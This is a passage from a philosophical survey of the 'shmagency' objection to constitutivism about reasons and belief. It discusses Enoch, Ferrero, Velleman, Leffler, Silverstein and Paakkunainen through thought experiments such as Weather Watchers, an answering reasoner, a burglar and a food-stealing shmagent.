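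If a Weather Watcher's beliefs aim at truth, it seems to be bound by rules of reasoning. Suppose a Weather Watcher believes that if the wind is from the west, it will rain, and that the wind is from the west. If both beliefs are true, it must also be true that it will rain. The Weather Watcher therefore seems to be at fault if it considers whether it will rain and does not conclude that it will. This does not depend on its being able to move or having any use for the forecast.

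### The epistemic shmagency objection

Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent, and Flowerree asks the corresponding question about belief. A true belief may be good as a belief, just as a sharp knife is good as a knife, but a person who is only cutting butter has no reason to sharpen her knife. Similarly, to show that someone should give up a false belief, one has to explain why it matters to her that her beliefs are good as beliefs.

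Flowerree's example is a woman called Alex, who learns from psychologists that people who overrate themselves and their prospects tend to be happier, succeed more often and cope better with disappointment. Alex decides to cultivate this optimism bias. She says she would rather be a "schmeliever", who regulates her attitudes by a norm of optimism, than a believer. Her decision may be unwise, but it makes sense, and it is hard to answer her by repeating that beliefs are supposed to be true.

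One might reply that nobody can avoid having beliefs. Flowerree answers with the case of Sam, who has a clinical diagnosis of paranoia and thinks that the postal service is spying on him. Paranoid thoughts have a standard, since some are better examples of paranoia than others. But even if Sam cannot stop having them, he has no reason to make them better examples of paranoia, and he should try to be as bad at it as he can.

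The comparison with Sam is not quite right. Sam can see from outside his paranoia that it is ruining his life, because he has other thoughts, which he takes to be true, about his work and his lack of sleep. Alex judges the value of accurate beliefs by relying on what she believes about the psychological research, and she would change her mind if the research turned out to be fraudulent. She can reject the norm of truth for some of her beliefs, but she decides to do so by relying on other beliefs that she still holds to that norm. This shows that she is not judging belief from outside it, as Sam judges his paranoia, though it does not prove that the norm has authority over her.

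Flowerree herself derives the norms of belief from agency. She follows Korsgaard in thinking that an action includes the agent's reasons for doing it. A complete description of what someone is doing mentions her act, her end and the beliefs that lead her to think the act will serve the end. Beliefs are part of an action as paint is part of a painting. If Alex asks why she should be a believer, the answer is that she is an agent, and agency requires it. Flowerree rejects the idea that we should believe what is true simply because it helps us to get what we want, since Alex's optimism might help her more.

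That answer is available to Alex, but not to a pure thinker that performs no actions. A Weather Watcher's beliefs are never part of a public action, so on Flowerree's account they would have only the sort of standard that knives have. Her account covers the Weather Watcher only if directing one's own thoughts is a kind of action. If most thinking happens to us, as Strawson argues, a being whose thoughts just follow one another would be bound by neither the norms of belief nor the norms of action.

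Hieronymi's distinction makes this exemption harder to accept. Alex can cultivate optimism because she can manage her mind, for instance by choosing which books to read. A Weather Watcher that cannot manage its mind might be happier if it expected sun, but it can come to expect sun only by settling whether the sun will shine, and its happiness is not evidence about that. Its only alternative to believing on the evidence is believing badly. If it is answerable for how it settles questions, the truth norm seems to have authority over it because it takes up those questions, whether or not it ever acts.

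### Leffler on requirements of coherence

In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) argues that constitutivism has the same trouble with norms that may seem too basic to escape. These are norms of structural rationality, which require a person's mental states to fit together. Under one of them, a person is irrational if she believes that p and that p implies q, but does not believe q. Another is close to the hypothetical imperative and concerns her intentions about means and ends. A Weather Watcher can violate the norm about beliefs but not the one about intentions, because it has no intentions.

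Leffler's first objection is that a being may never have had the feature supposed to ground the norm. He describes creatures that have "shmeliefs" in place of beliefs. They might entertain claims, as an adult does when she plays make-believe with a child. They might have what Tamar Gendler calls aliefs, automatic responses like the sense that ghosts are about on a dark night, which can persist in someone who firmly believes it is safe to go out. Or they might have only intuitions, which can survive the evidence against them. Leffler says the gambler's fallacy still doesn't strike him as a fallacy, although he studied statistics years ago. None of these states aims at truth, so a norm that comes from the aim of belief does not apply to a creature that has only these states.

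Leffler thinks the norm should apply. He asks us to imagine someone in a political discussion who refuses to respond to contrary evidence because he only entertains his claims, or only finds them intuitive. This would be outrageous, but perhaps because he is putting his claims forward for others to accept. Leffler grants that the norm might bind him for some other reason, such as the value of good public discussion. A rooted creature that spends its life imagining storms, and never takes one to be real, misleads nobody. It is natural to say that the creature has no opinions about the weather, rather than irrational ones. Constitutivists about belief can accept this exemption without giving up much.

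The other objection applies to constitutivists who say that the norms bind us because having beliefs is valuable. True beliefs are often valuable, but Leffler points out that a shmelief is sometimes better. He suggests that it may be better to alieve in Santa than to believe that Santa does not exist. If a burglar will kill your family unless you have some irrational combination of attitudes, it is better to have that combination. So the value of believing does not show that we should be believers rather than something very similar that allows exceptions.

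Shah and Velleman offer a possible answer. They say that when we deliberate about whether to believe something, the question gives way to whether it is true, so a bribe or a threat has no place in the deliberation. Leffler responds that one can still ask whether it is better to be a deliberator or a "shmeliberator", who reasons towards useful attitudes rather than true ones. The question makes sense for someone who could change which of the two she is. But a shmeliberator that wants to know which attitudes are useful needs to get that right, so it must also do some ordinary deliberating. If it never asks what is true, it is unclear in what sense it reasons.

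Leffler also considers an early theory of Southwood's that does not mention action. On this theory, norms of coherence bind us because they are constitutive of having a first-person standpoint, which consists of the beliefs, desires, hopes and fears that determine what matters to someone. A Weather Watcher has such a standpoint, since it cares a great deal about rain. These norms would therefore bind it even if it never acts, mentally or otherwise.

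Leffler replies with creatures he calls Mercurians, whose desires and values change with every fashion, for no reason. He thinks nothing really matters to them, so they have only "shmandpoints". But they may be intelligent and able to reflect, and he sees no reason to exempt them from norms of coherence. His objection is strongest if Mercurians still have ordinary beliefs. A Mercurian Weather Watcher might long for rain in the morning and sun by noon, and care about neither for long. Suppose it believes that a west wind brings rain and that the wind is from the west, but does not conclude that it will rain. It seems to make the same mistake as a Weather Watcher that has always loved rain and also fails to draw the conclusion. So the reason it ought to draw the conclusion does not seem to depend on what it cares about.

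## 2006 to 2018: Enoch's shmagent and the reply that agency cannot be escaped

Leffler's shmeliefs and shmandpoints derive from the shmagent, which Enoch (2006) introduced in *Agency, shmagency* as an objection to constitutivism about action. Setiya had attacked Velleman's account of agency. Enoch instead grants, for the sake of argument, that constitutivists have found the constitutive feature of agency and correctly derived norms from it, but argues that these norms would still lack the authority constitutivists claim for them.

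### Enoch's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The standards that make up an activity have authority over a person only if she has a reason to take part in the activity.
2. Agency is no exception. Norms that follow from what an agent is have authority over someone only if she has a reason to be an agent.
3. These norms cannot supply that reason, because they have no authority over her until she has it.
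4. So at least one reason, the reason to be an agent, must get its authority from somewhere else.
5. So agency is not the source of all normative authority.

The first step fits games well. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) gives the example of a chess match in a building that starts to collapse. Advancing the rook may still be the correct chess move, but the player should leave the building.

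If the rest of the argument works, a constitutivist can establish only conditional claims, such as "If Anna has reason to be an agent, she has reason to keep her promises." Enoch denies that anyone could find a reason to be an agent just by examining what agency is, though he does not deny that Anna has one.

The second step needs more support, because agency might differ from chess in a way that matters. Enoch supports it with the example of the shmagent. Suppose Korsgaard tells the shmagent that nobody can act without aiming to constitute himself as an agent. He replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." He may not be an agent, and what he does may be "shmaction" rather than action, but he is happy with that and asks why he should be an agent at all.

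### A sceptic and a kind of being

In that exchange the shmagent is both a sceptic who asks for a reason and an example of a being that lacks the constitutive feature of agency, whether or not it speaks. A constitutivist might show that the sceptic defeats himself by speaking, but nothing would follow about a shmagent that stays silent.

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, states the objection without an imagined speaker. If constitutivism is true, we must be unable to escape the features of agency that explain our reasons, but we can escape them, so constitutivism is false. If escaping these features means only lacking them, constitutivists already accept that it is possible. If it means rejecting them while still asking what to do, it is much harder, and this is what the sceptic claims to have done.

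The sceptic doubts only that moral duties ultimately get their authority from agency. As Ferrero points out, the sceptic might still believe that everyone has such duties, and even that we can work out what they are by studying agency.

### Why agency is not like chess

Ferrero rejects the second step of Enoch's argument because he thinks agency differs from every ordinary activity in two respects. First, he says, it has the largest jurisdiction. Anyone who plays chess, signs a contract or joins an army is also exercising agency. Agency also covers behaviour that belongs to no other activity. A chess player who leaves the board to answer the door is not making a move, but she gets up on purpose. Even someone who suspended all her commitments at once to ask which were worth resuming would still be acting as an agent while she thought about it.

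Agency is also closed under reflection. A player who wonders whether chess is a waste of time has to step outside the game, at least in thought, because no rule of chess settles the matter. But a person who wonders whether to go on being an agent cannot step outside agency in the same way, because she is looking for reasons for action, which is part of what agents do.

These two features create a dilemma for the shmagent. If he really wants a reason, he is already taking part in the practice of asking for and giving reasons, so he is not outside agency. If he is completely indifferent to that practice, he is not asking for anything. He might make the exact sounds of the speech Enoch wrote for him, but Ferrero thinks this would be a bizarre coincidence. It would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot trained to recite the speech would.

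People can still leave agency deliberately, for instance by taking a sleeping pill or by suicide. But a woman considering a sleeping pill is not a shmagent. She wants to know whether she has good enough reason to take it, and if she decides to, she has to fetch the pill and swallow it. She remains committed to the standards of agency until the pill takes effect.

Silverstein objects to calling this inescapability, since you can also leave your office only by doing something in it, and your office is not inescapable. The comparison shows that being inside something when you ask about it proves very little. But the standards of practical reasoning settle whether you should take the pill, which the rules of an office cannot do for the question of whether to leave it. Ferrero's case therefore depends mainly on closure, and much less on how hard agency is to leave.

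### A different conception of agency

Ferrero also finds it odd that shmactions are supposed to be so similar to actions. If a being is indifferent to everything that guides agents, we have no reason to expect it to behave like an agent. He compares Enoch's description to a joke that explains the telegraph as a very long dog, which wags its tail in Springfield when you pat its head in Boston, and then explains radio as the same thing without the dog.

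The joke is fair if the shmagent does not respond to reasons at all. But if he lacks only Korsgaard's commitment to universal law, his resemblance to us is easy to explain, because a merely instrumental reasoner can hold a job, book a holiday and argue about a bill much as anyone else does.

Ferrero answers this sort of shmagent differently, by distinguishing the concept of agency from conceptions of it. The concept, which everyone in the debate shares, is of a being that chooses between alternatives and acts intentionally. Korsgaard and Velleman offer competing conceptions, which are detailed accounts of what this involves. A shmagent who makes choices for reasons but does not aim at self-constitution is an agent under the shared concept, so he has not escaped agency, though he may have shown that Korsgaard's conception of it is wrong.

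This reply protects constitutivism as a strategy but leaves particular versions of it open to counterexamples. If a merely instrumental reasoner is possible, any theory on which it is not an agent has a problem. Only agency in the general sense is immune to challenge from outside, and Ferrero admits that it may be too thin to yield substantive norms. Evan Tiffany, writing in the next stage of the debate, thinks constitutivists never succeed in deriving such norms from it.

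### The regress of "uberagency"

A critic might say that agency and shmagency are both optional, and that we choose between them from some neutral position, which Ferrero calls "uberagency". A constitutivist could then try to derive norms from uberagency, since everyone who makes the choice would be an uberagent. But the critic could imagine a "shm-uberagent" who is indifferent to the standards of uberagency and asks for a reason to care about them. Discussing that question would require a still higher position, and someone could be indifferent to its standards too.

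The regress shows that if Enoch's objection works against agency, it also works against any other activity anyone might propose as the source of norms.

Ferrero thinks the regress stops once we reach an activity that is inescapable. An uberagent compares two options and looks for a reason to prefer one, which is what agents do. "Uberagency" therefore seems to be another word for agency, and the choice takes place within agency after all.

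To describe a real alternative, the critic would have to replace all the concepts that go with agency, including choice, intention and autonomy. Shmagents would then have their own domain, which Ferrero suggests calling the "shmractical". He doubts that we can form any idea of what this domain would be like. That could be a limit of our imagination rather than of what is possible. But a critic who asks why we should be agents rather than something else needs to give some account of the alternative.

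### Taking part under protest

Enoch anticipated part of this reply in 2006. He suggests that even if a person cannot opt out of agency, she might take part in it half-heartedly, without accepting its constitutive aims as her own.

Ferrero considers someone forced to play chess at gunpoint. Her moves may all be legal, and some may be clever, but she would make an illegal move at once if it helped her escape. He thinks she is only pretending to play. Pretending is itself something people do on purpose, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent. People who struggle to keep their resolutions or resist temptation may find agency tiring and wish that less were expected of them, but they still cannot opt out of it.

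But there are other ways to take part under protest. A tax inspector might believe that the tax she collects is unjust and that her job is not worth doing. She still applies the official standards carefully and would count a wrong sum as a mistake, so she is not pretending to inspect anyone's accounts. Someone could likewise be guided by Velleman's aim of self-understanding while thinking it worthless. Telling her that she has the aim is not enough, because she already knows this.

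### Whether agency can justify itself

Ferrero's argument shows that someone who wants to know whether she has a reason to be an agent has to look for it as an agent. He does not claim that the argument gives her such a reason. This inquiry raises a worry about circularity, because she has to use the standards of practical reasoning to decide whether to go on following them.

He answers by comparing two questions about theoretical reasoning. The first is whether a rule of inference is justified, such as the rule that takes a Weather Watcher from its beliefs about the west wind to the conclusion that it will rain. We should not use the rule to justify itself, because it has to meet a further criterion, which is that it leads to the truth. The second question is whether this criterion is itself correct. We cannot ask that in the same way, because the criterion determines what counts as correct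 in theoretical reasoning. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal and are not themselves legal moves.

According to Ferrero, a person who asks whether to be an agent already accepts that the standards of practical reasoning determine what counts as a correct answer. She is asking whether to keep guiding her conduct by them, so her reasoning is not circular. She may turn out to have no reason to do so, depending on which conception of agency is right.

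An agent who discovered that she had no reason at all to be an agent ought to stop responding to reasons immediately. But any step she took in order to stop would itself be a response to the reason she had just discovered. Someone who plans to fall asleep does not have this problem, because she can follow her reasons until she drops off. Ferrero thinks the paradox casts some doubt on whether it makes sense to demand that agents justify their present agency.

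Enoch had already complained that an argument of this sort shows at most that the sceptic cannot exist, not that he is wrong. Ferrero accepts that he disarms this sceptic without refuting him. He compares the difficulty to one that Barry Stroud raised in 1968 for arguments against scepticism in general. Stroud argued that we cannot establish how the world is just by finding out what we have to believe to think at all. Such arguments may show that no one can consistently reject a belief, without showing that the belief is true. Ferrero thinks even this is a strong result for beings like us, but he allows that sceptical doubts might be open to beings with very different minds.

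### Velleman's reply

Velleman replied to Enoch in *How We Get Along*, published in the same year as Ferrero's paper. He says the aim of action is "constitutively inescapable for you as an agent". He means that if you lack this aim, you are not engaged in practical reasoning, so you cannot demand reasons for acting or for having aims.

As Silverstein reports, Velleman also thinks Enoch's question is ambiguous. The person who asks it may be trying to choose between agency and shmagency as alternatives. In that case he is an agent, and his question is what philosophers now call the internal one. Otherwise he must be facing what Velleman calls "alternatoids" and trying to make an "autonomish shmoice" between them. This is the external question, and it is hard to see what would count as answering it, because someone making a shmoice is not looking for a reason.

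Velleman explicitly allows for shmagents as a kind of being and concludes that no reasons for action apply to them. He says that without the aim of self-understanding we would be "exempt from the force of reasons altogether" (quoted in Clark 2014, *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*).

Velleman even accepts a mild version of shmagency. Some people make sense of themselves by telling stories about their lives, while others look for the causes of what they do, and he thinks that nothing in the nature of agency determines which is right. Ferrero replies that this concedes nothing to Enoch, because someone who switches from stories to causes is still an agent, though in a different way.

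Clark doubts that Velleman has found a single motive that nobody can escape. Someone looking for her keys must want to find them, and someone looking for a dog must want to find the dog, but it does not follow that there is one thing that everyone who searches wants to find. On Velleman's theory, someone who cries or closes a door on purpose is trying to do so in a way that makes sense. Clark argues that even if this is true of every action, it does not follow that all agents share one motive.

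He adds that even a shared motive might not give everyone the same reasons, because what it makes sense for a person to do may always depend on the desires she happens to have. Singing at a funeral might make sense for one mourner and be baffling in another. If so, there might be no act that the aim of self-understanding gives every agent a reason to perform, even though no agent could escape that aim.

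### Enoch's second paper

Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, grants that we may be unable to avoid being agents but denies that this matters. He thinks the step from "You inescapably do this" to "You should do this" is no better than the step from "You actually do this" to "You should do this".

His example is a reluctant patriot who thinks patriotism is morally unjustified and has tried to get rid of his own. But the national anthem still moves him, and he still cares how his country's tennis team does. Even if he cannot stop caring, it doesn't follow that he should care, and he is fairly sure that he shouldn't. Like the tax inspector, the patriot isn't pretending, although the inspector could resign.

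Enoch also thinks his critics misunderstand the role of the sceptic, who stands for a problem that arises from our own commitments and does not have to be a person with a position. On his view, they do not win by showing that an opponent cannot state his position without defeating himself. Suppose a philosopher argues that writing papers instead of books corrupts thought, and publishes the argument in a paper. She may be a hypocrite, but people who write papers still have to find out whether she is right.

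The two answers concern different roles of the shmagent. The example of the paper shows that the objection doesn't need a speaker. The example of the patriot shows that it doesn't need a being outside agency either, since an agent can find that he has an aim and ask why he should respect it. The objection doesn't depend on whether shmagents exist in either case.

Enoch also suggests that the norms of agency would seem to undermine themselves if they sometimes advised people to give up being agents, though according to Silverstein he does not press this point very hard. But any sensible norm will sometimes advise a tired person to sleep, without losing its authority.

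### Ferrero's answer to the second paper

Leffler defends Ferrero's side of this exchange and reports Ferrero's answers from *Inescapability Revisited* (2018). That paper distinguishes several kinds of inescapability, three of which matter most here. Agency is metaphysically inescapable in the sense that anyone who is awake is always either intervening in events or refraining from doing so. A motive is psychologically inescapable if a person cannot get rid of it, like the patriot's love of the anthem. Agency is dialectically inescapable because anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already exercising agency by asking.

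Ferrero thinks only the last of these helps constitutivism. He agrees with Enoch about the patriot, because being stuck with a motive does not give it authority, and an addict may be just as stuck with a craving. He uses dialectical inescapability only to show that nobody can raise the external question. He does not argue that because we cannot help following the norms of agency, we should follow them. As Leffler says, constitutivists still have to explain where the authority of the norms comes from, and they can use other features of agency to do so.

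On the second point, Ferrero replies that he needed to treat the shmagent as a speaker. Enoch's original objection assumed that someone could stand outside agency and ask for a reason to enter it, and the natural way to test this assumption is to imagine someone trying. The critic of papers differs because she works inside the practice and has an argument that it is harmful. Enoch has not given a similar argument against agency. If somebody shows that the norms of agency are inconsistent, constitutivists will have to respond, but Ferrero thinks the burden of proof is now on their critics.

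This is a reasonable answer to Enoch's 2006 objection, but it makes the reply modest. Nobody can complain about breathing without breathing, yet this gives no one a reason to breathe. Ferrero can say that reasons are more closely related to a complaint than breath is, since we judge a complaint by whether there are good reasons for it. Someone who argues that she has no reason to respond to reasons therefore relies on the standard she rejects. That commits her to the general practice of responding to reasons, but not to self-understanding or universal law, unless a particular theory can show that these are part of the practice.

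Ferrero also considers whether someone could be completely alienated from her own agency. A being might watch its motives and movements as though they belonged to someone else, much as Strawson's creatures watch the weather. It would not be an agent and would have no practical questions to ask. A person might instead disown every motive she finds in herself, but she would still exercise agency in disowning them. This second case is close to the protest Enoch had in mind, and it shows that someone can take such a protest very far and still be an agent.

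### Beings that argue and a being that only answers

The merely instrumental reasoner is clearly an agent. It wants to know what to do, can ask why it should follow any particular norm, and would act on a good answer. It cannot coherently claim to be indifferent to reasons while it looks for the best means to its ends. But if it asks why it should act only on principles that could be universal law, the reply to Enoch that agency is inescapable does not help. Korsgaard would still have to show that acting for reasons at all commits the reasoner to universal law, which she tries to do in her argument against particularistic willing.

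The same is true of any shmagent that plans and asks for reasons but lacks the aim that some constitutivist has proposed. By contrast, a shmagent that does not respond to reasons at all is no better placed to object than the parrot.

Ferrero regards Weather Watchers and wantons as harmless shmagents because neither can raise a challenge, but a Weather Watcher can come close to asking Enoch's question. If it has to watch a flood approach, it may wonder whether it would be better off with limbs. This involves no contradiction, because it is asking what would be good for it, not deciding what to do. A constitutivist can reply that the Weather Watcher has no reason to become an agent. Ferrero doubts that anything could have a reason to enter agency before it is an agent, because entering agency is not an action. If the Weather Watcher directs its attention on purpose, however, it is already an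 agent in its inquiries, and his argument applies to it there.

The answering reasoner is harder to classify because it has only part of what Ferrero includes in agency. It can ask for and give reasons, as when it listens to Anna's objections and corrects its verdict, but it never shapes its conduct in response to a reason.

Suppose Anna asks the reasoner whether a being like itself has any reason to be an agent. It goes through the arguments of Enoch, Ferrero and Velleman and concludes that it has none. If giving this answer is an intentional action, the reasoner is an agent after all and has defeated itself in the way Ferrero describes. But its answers may simply come when someone asks it a question, as the name of a river may come to you when someone asks for one. In that case, it would not be doing anything for a reason, even while discussing reasons for action.

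Ferrero cannot treat the answering reasoner as he treats the parrot, which would recite the same words even if the argument were a bad one. The answering reasoner would change its answer if Anna found a mistake, so it is no coincidence that what it says resembles what a philosopher would say. In his dilemma, Ferrero assumed that a speaker either takes part in the argument as an agent or only makes noises, and the answering reasoner seems to do neither.

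He could say that the reasoner has not raised the practical question, since it is not wondering what to do and nothing in its conduct depends on the answer. Fix's *Intellectual Isolation* supports part of this response. Fix argues against the view that practical reason is just theoretical reason applied to reasons for action. If that view were right, he thinks, practical judgments would have nothing to do with action, so I could not act from my judgments about my own reasons, and then those reasons could not exist. On this argument, the answering reasoner has no reasons for action of its own to be right or wrong about. Its judgments about Anna's reasons can still be true, because she can act on them.

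If this is correct, closure under reflection does not bring the answering reasoner inside agency. Closure applies to practical reflection, in which someone works out what to do, and the reasoner's thinking is theoretical even when it is about action. It can consider all five steps of Enoch's argument without relying on the norms that the argument questions. Anna cannot do this for long, because once she asks what the argument means for her own life, she is asking as an agent and Ferrero's reply applies to her.

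A small change in the reasoner would remove its exemption. Suppose that before it answers, it asks Anna what the house would cost to repair. If the question merely comes to it, as its answers do, it is still exempt. But if it asks because it has set out to give her a correct answer and needs the figure, it is taking the means to an end and is therefore an agent in the standard sense. The hypothetical imperative then requires it to ask for the figure or stop trying to answer.

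## 2012 to 2018: whether it matters that non-agents are exempt

Suppose that an answering reasoner, or some kind of shmagent, really is outside agency and the norms of action do not bind it. Whether this is harmless, as constitutivists might think, depends on which beings are exempt. Constitutivists can exempt a creature that can only think with little damage to their view, but exempting a burglar would damage it considerably.

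### Tiffany on thin and thick agency

In 2012 Evan Tiffany defended Enoch's conclusion with an argument that could exempt the burglar from the norms of agency. He accepts Ferrero's point that nobody can ask for a reason to be an agent without exercising agency, but he thinks this is true only of agency in a minimal sense, such as the ability to act for reasons. Constitutivists start from a richer conception of agency to derive substantial norms, as Korsgaard does when she includes a commitment to the categorical imperative. A burglar who picks a house, waits for the owners to leave and brings the right tools is acting for reasons, but he may lack that commitment. If so, he has thin agency without thick agency.

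Tiffany makes the familiar charge that constitutivists equivocate on "agency", and insists that they must use the word in the same sense when they explain what their norms require and when they explain why anyone should care about them. If they use the thick sense, the burglar could ask why he should be that sort of agent, and if they use the thin sense, Tiffany thinks the norms would be very weak.

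Leffler replies that Tiffany begs the question by assuming that there are two kinds of agency. Constitutivists usually claim to describe intentional agency as such. If Korsgaard describes it correctly, everyone who acts for reasons is already committed to the categorical imperative, including a burglar who thinks he isn't. She can still allow that animals have a different kind of agency, with different norms.

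A comparison with chemistry shows why this need not be equivocation. People can recognise water by its look and taste without knowing what it contains. A chemist who discovers that it contains hydrogen can then draw conclusions about everything they recognise as water, without distinguishing thin water from thick water. But the chemist has evidence about the stuff in rivers, and a constitutivist needs an equally good argument that everyone who acts for reasons has the feature she describes.

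Leffler's charge is therefore fair against Tiffany's claim that inescapable agency is too thin to yield substantial norms, since thin agency might involve more than it seems to. However, the charge does not supply the argument constitutivists need. Korsgaard tries to supply it with her argument against particularistic willing, but even if that argument succeeds, it commits the burglar only to having some general principle, which could be to take whatever he can safely carry.

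Leffler also asks why we should believe that more than one kind of agency bears on norms. Elijah Millgram's work suggests an answer. Walden reports that Millgram compares theories of action to styles of computer programming. Someone had to invent structured programming, and it would be foolish for computer scientists to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. Millgram thinks that ways of organising action are also solutions to design problems, and that people can devise new ones. If he is right, a woman who tests her maxims and a burglar who only plans could both be agents who organise their actions differently. A constitutivist could still look for something the two share, but it would have to be something the burglar has, which would push the constitutivist back towards a thin conception of agency.

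### Silverstein on the source of authority

Tiffany is arguing against constitutivists who explain the authority of their norms by saying that nobody can escape agency. Silverstein thinks they should give up this explanation, since anyone can escape agency by falling asleep. He traces the authority of the norms to a connection between reasons and reasoning. His account has six steps:

1. Someone has reasons for action only if she is capable of acting for reasons.
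2. She is capable of acting for reasons only if her reasoning can lead her to act.
3. Only agents can act on the basis of reasoning, because the constitutive feature of agency makes this possible.
4. So only agents have reasons for action.
5. For a consideration to be a reason for action just is for it to bear in the right way on action's constitutive aim.
6. So the norm that comes from this aim does not get its authority from any other norm, or from itself.

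On this account, the norm has authority over someone because she is an agent, whether or not it is good that she is one. Silverstein illustrates this by supposing that action constitutively aims at pleasure. Henry Sidgwick observed that people who pursue pleasure too single-mindedly tend to miss it. Under the norm, a man at a party might therefore have reason to stop monitoring his enjoyment, and even to stop deliberating for a while. This would not undermine the norm, since he is an agent when he has that reason.

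A shmagent, on the other hand, has no reason to become an agent or to stay as it is. Silverstein compares it to someone asleep, who cannot wake up for a reason. A squirrel that digs up tulip bulbs is doing something, but it is not acting for a reason, so it has no reason to leave the bulbs alone. Silverstein also rejects the suggestion that shmagents might have reasons for "shmaction" instead. He says we could call what rocks do "raction", but inventing the word would not show that there are reasons for raction.

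This exemption is complete, but it seems to cover few beings. The second step requires only that someone's reasoning can lead her to act, and the burglar's reasoning does. A constitutivist who accepts this test will find it hard to say that the burglar has no reasons for action merely because he never thinks about universal law. Silverstein acknowledges that some philosophers think someone needs only a desire and a belief to act for a reason. He replies that this is a dispute about what action is, and that Enoch promised to grant constitutivists their views on that. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but readers who don't grant those views still need to know whether the burglar is exempt.

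*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* considers the proposal that someone can respond to a consideration as a reason without representing it as one, which would make the test easier to pass. A burglar who turns back when he hears a dog could then be responding to a reason even if he never thinks about reasons. The paper finds the proposal promising but argues that it requires a reductive account of reasons for action, one that explains what they are in other terms. Silverstein's fifth step is such an account.

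The fifth step is also the easiest to dispute. Even if only agents have reasons for action, the standards of agency might not determine what those reasons are. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen gives the example of a player who will probably lose her home unless she loses a game of chess. She is choosing between chess moves, but her reason to choose bad ones comes from outside chess. Similarly, perhaps only agents can choose, but something other than the nature of agency determines what they should choose. The first four steps would then explain why non-agents are exempt, without showing that constitutivism is true.

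### Paakkunainen on reasons to be an agent

Paakkunainen defends constitutivism against Enoch without relying on Silverstein's account. Enoch claims that the norms of agency have authority only over someone who has a reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen asks what such a reason would contribute. If it does not come from the nature of agency, then constitutivism is not the most basic account of reasons, as Enoch maintains. If it does, constitutivists have to explain how, but they already have to explain this for every other reason, such as Anna's reason to keep a promise. A reason to be an agent would not help them explain it, and Paakkunainen finds it hard to see why the lack of one would prevent them from doing so.

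She supports this by comparing reasons to red things. If there were only a hundred red things in the world, they would be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, perhaps together with facts about typical viewers. Nothing else would have to be red to make them so. Likewise, facts about agency might make certain considerations reasons without there having to be a further reason to be an agent.

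One might object that reasons are not like colours. Some philosophers, including Enoch, doubt that anything non-normative could fully explain why something is a reason. Paakkunainen replies that this doubt is general and that a critic should press it directly, since asking why anyone should be an agent adds nothing to it. That seems right, but her comparison with colours removes an obstacle to the constitutivist's explanation without supplying the explanation.

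Unlike Ferrero and Silverstein, Paakkunainen thinks a shmagent can intelligibly ask for a reason to be an agent. Even though it has no use for practical reasons itself, it might be good at philosophy, follow Enoch's argument and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. She agrees with Enoch that it does not matter who asks this question.

Her own sketch of how agency might produce reasons has two parts. The first is that reasons for action are the considerations someone takes into account when deliberating well. The second, much more controversial, is that deliberating well is the same as deliberating well by the standards of agency. A good jewel thief gives proper weight to the guard's habits and the price of emeralds, but this does not mean that people generally have reason to act as the thief does. A constitutivist has to explain why deliberating well as an agent is different.

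Paakkunainen suggests that the constitutivist first defend an account of agency on independent grounds, then compare its standards with our most important judgments about what people have reason to do. If the standards and judgments match closely, the best explanation may be that good deliberation just is deliberation that meets the standards of agency.

### A shmagent that steals food

Paakkunainen's argument is easiest to test on a shmagent that does harm. Such a shmagent might take food from a family's kitchen every night, so that the children go hungry. If only agents have the reasons that come from agency, the shmagent has no such reason to stop. But the parents still have reason to bolt the door, and a human thief would still have reason to leave the food alone. They don't need a reason to be agents in order to have these reasons, and the shmagent doesn't cast doubt on them, however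 much harm it does.

The exemption looks more or less reasonable depending on what the shmagent is like. If it takes bread as a fox takes hens, we may accept that it has no reason to stop. But suppose it hears a child crying, understands that the child is hungry, and weighs this against the trouble of looking for food elsewhere. Many people would say that it has a reason to stop and is ignoring it. A theory that classifies this creature as a non-agent with no reasons conflicts with that judgment, so it does badly by the method Paakkunainen recommends. Her argument shows that constitutivists do not need to supply a reason to be an agent, but it does not defend a theory that draws the boundary of agency in the wrong place.

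### Rosati on the value of agency

Connie Rosati (2016) offers an answer to the question that Paakkunainen thinks constitutivists can ignore. According to Leffler, Rosati argues that agents differ from shmagents more than Enoch assumes, and that seeing how much shows how valuable agency is. If a shmagent is nearly the same as a person, it may not seem to matter which of the two Anna is. But if becoming a shmagent meant losing her ability to make commitments, for example, she would have good reason not to become one.

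Leffler points out that this answers a sceptic only if Rosati can explain why agency is valuable without deriving its value from agency itself. This is a problem for any constitutivist who wants to use her answer, because the most basic value would then come from something other than agency. It is less of a problem for Rosati, who denies that her view is constitutivist.

Caroline Arruda, whom Leffler also discusses, argues that we should be full-fledged agents because it lets us pursue other valuable projects. An argument of this kind applies to people who already have projects. It does not give the shmagent in the kitchen a reason to stop stealing, and it may not give the burglar one either, since he values his agency partly because burglary requires it.

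Rosati and Paakkunainen also disagree about how far a norm has to satisfy a sceptic. Paakkunainen suggests that the request for a reason to be an agent seemed pressing because Enoch was originally responding to Korsgaard and to Rosati's earlier work. Both held that someone who is well informed and thinking clearly cannot plausibly doubt a genuine requirement. Paakkunainen replies that well-informed philosophers disagree about most theories, so constitutivism should not have to meet this standard. If she is right, a norm can bind an agent who has heard all the arguments and still doubts its authority.

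### Whether reasons without agency bind non-agents

Moral realists can accept that a pure thinker has no reasons for action, even though they think such reasons do not depend on the nature of agents. Suppose a pure thinker knows that a child is drowning. The realist can say that the child's death would be terrible, and that anybody who can help has a reason to. But a reason for action is a reason for someone to do something, and there is nothing the pure thinker can do.

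Constitutivists and realists agree that the pure thinker has no reason to rescue the child, but they explain this differently. Constitutivists hold that the pure thinker lacks what would make the child's danger a reason for it to act. Realists hold that the danger is already the right sort of consideration, but that the pure thinker cannot respond to it in action. A realist could instead insist that the pure thinker has a reason to rescue the child but cannot act on it. She would then have to explain why the lake does not have the same reason.

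The realist, Silverstein, Velleman and Street agree about the pure thinker only as long as it cannot affect anyone. If it had an arm that moved whenever it concluded that the arm should move, the realist would say it had a reason to pull the child out. Silverstein's account seems to imply the same, because the thinker's reasoning could then lead to action. Velleman, however, would also require it to have an inclination towards self-understanding, and Street would require it to value something.

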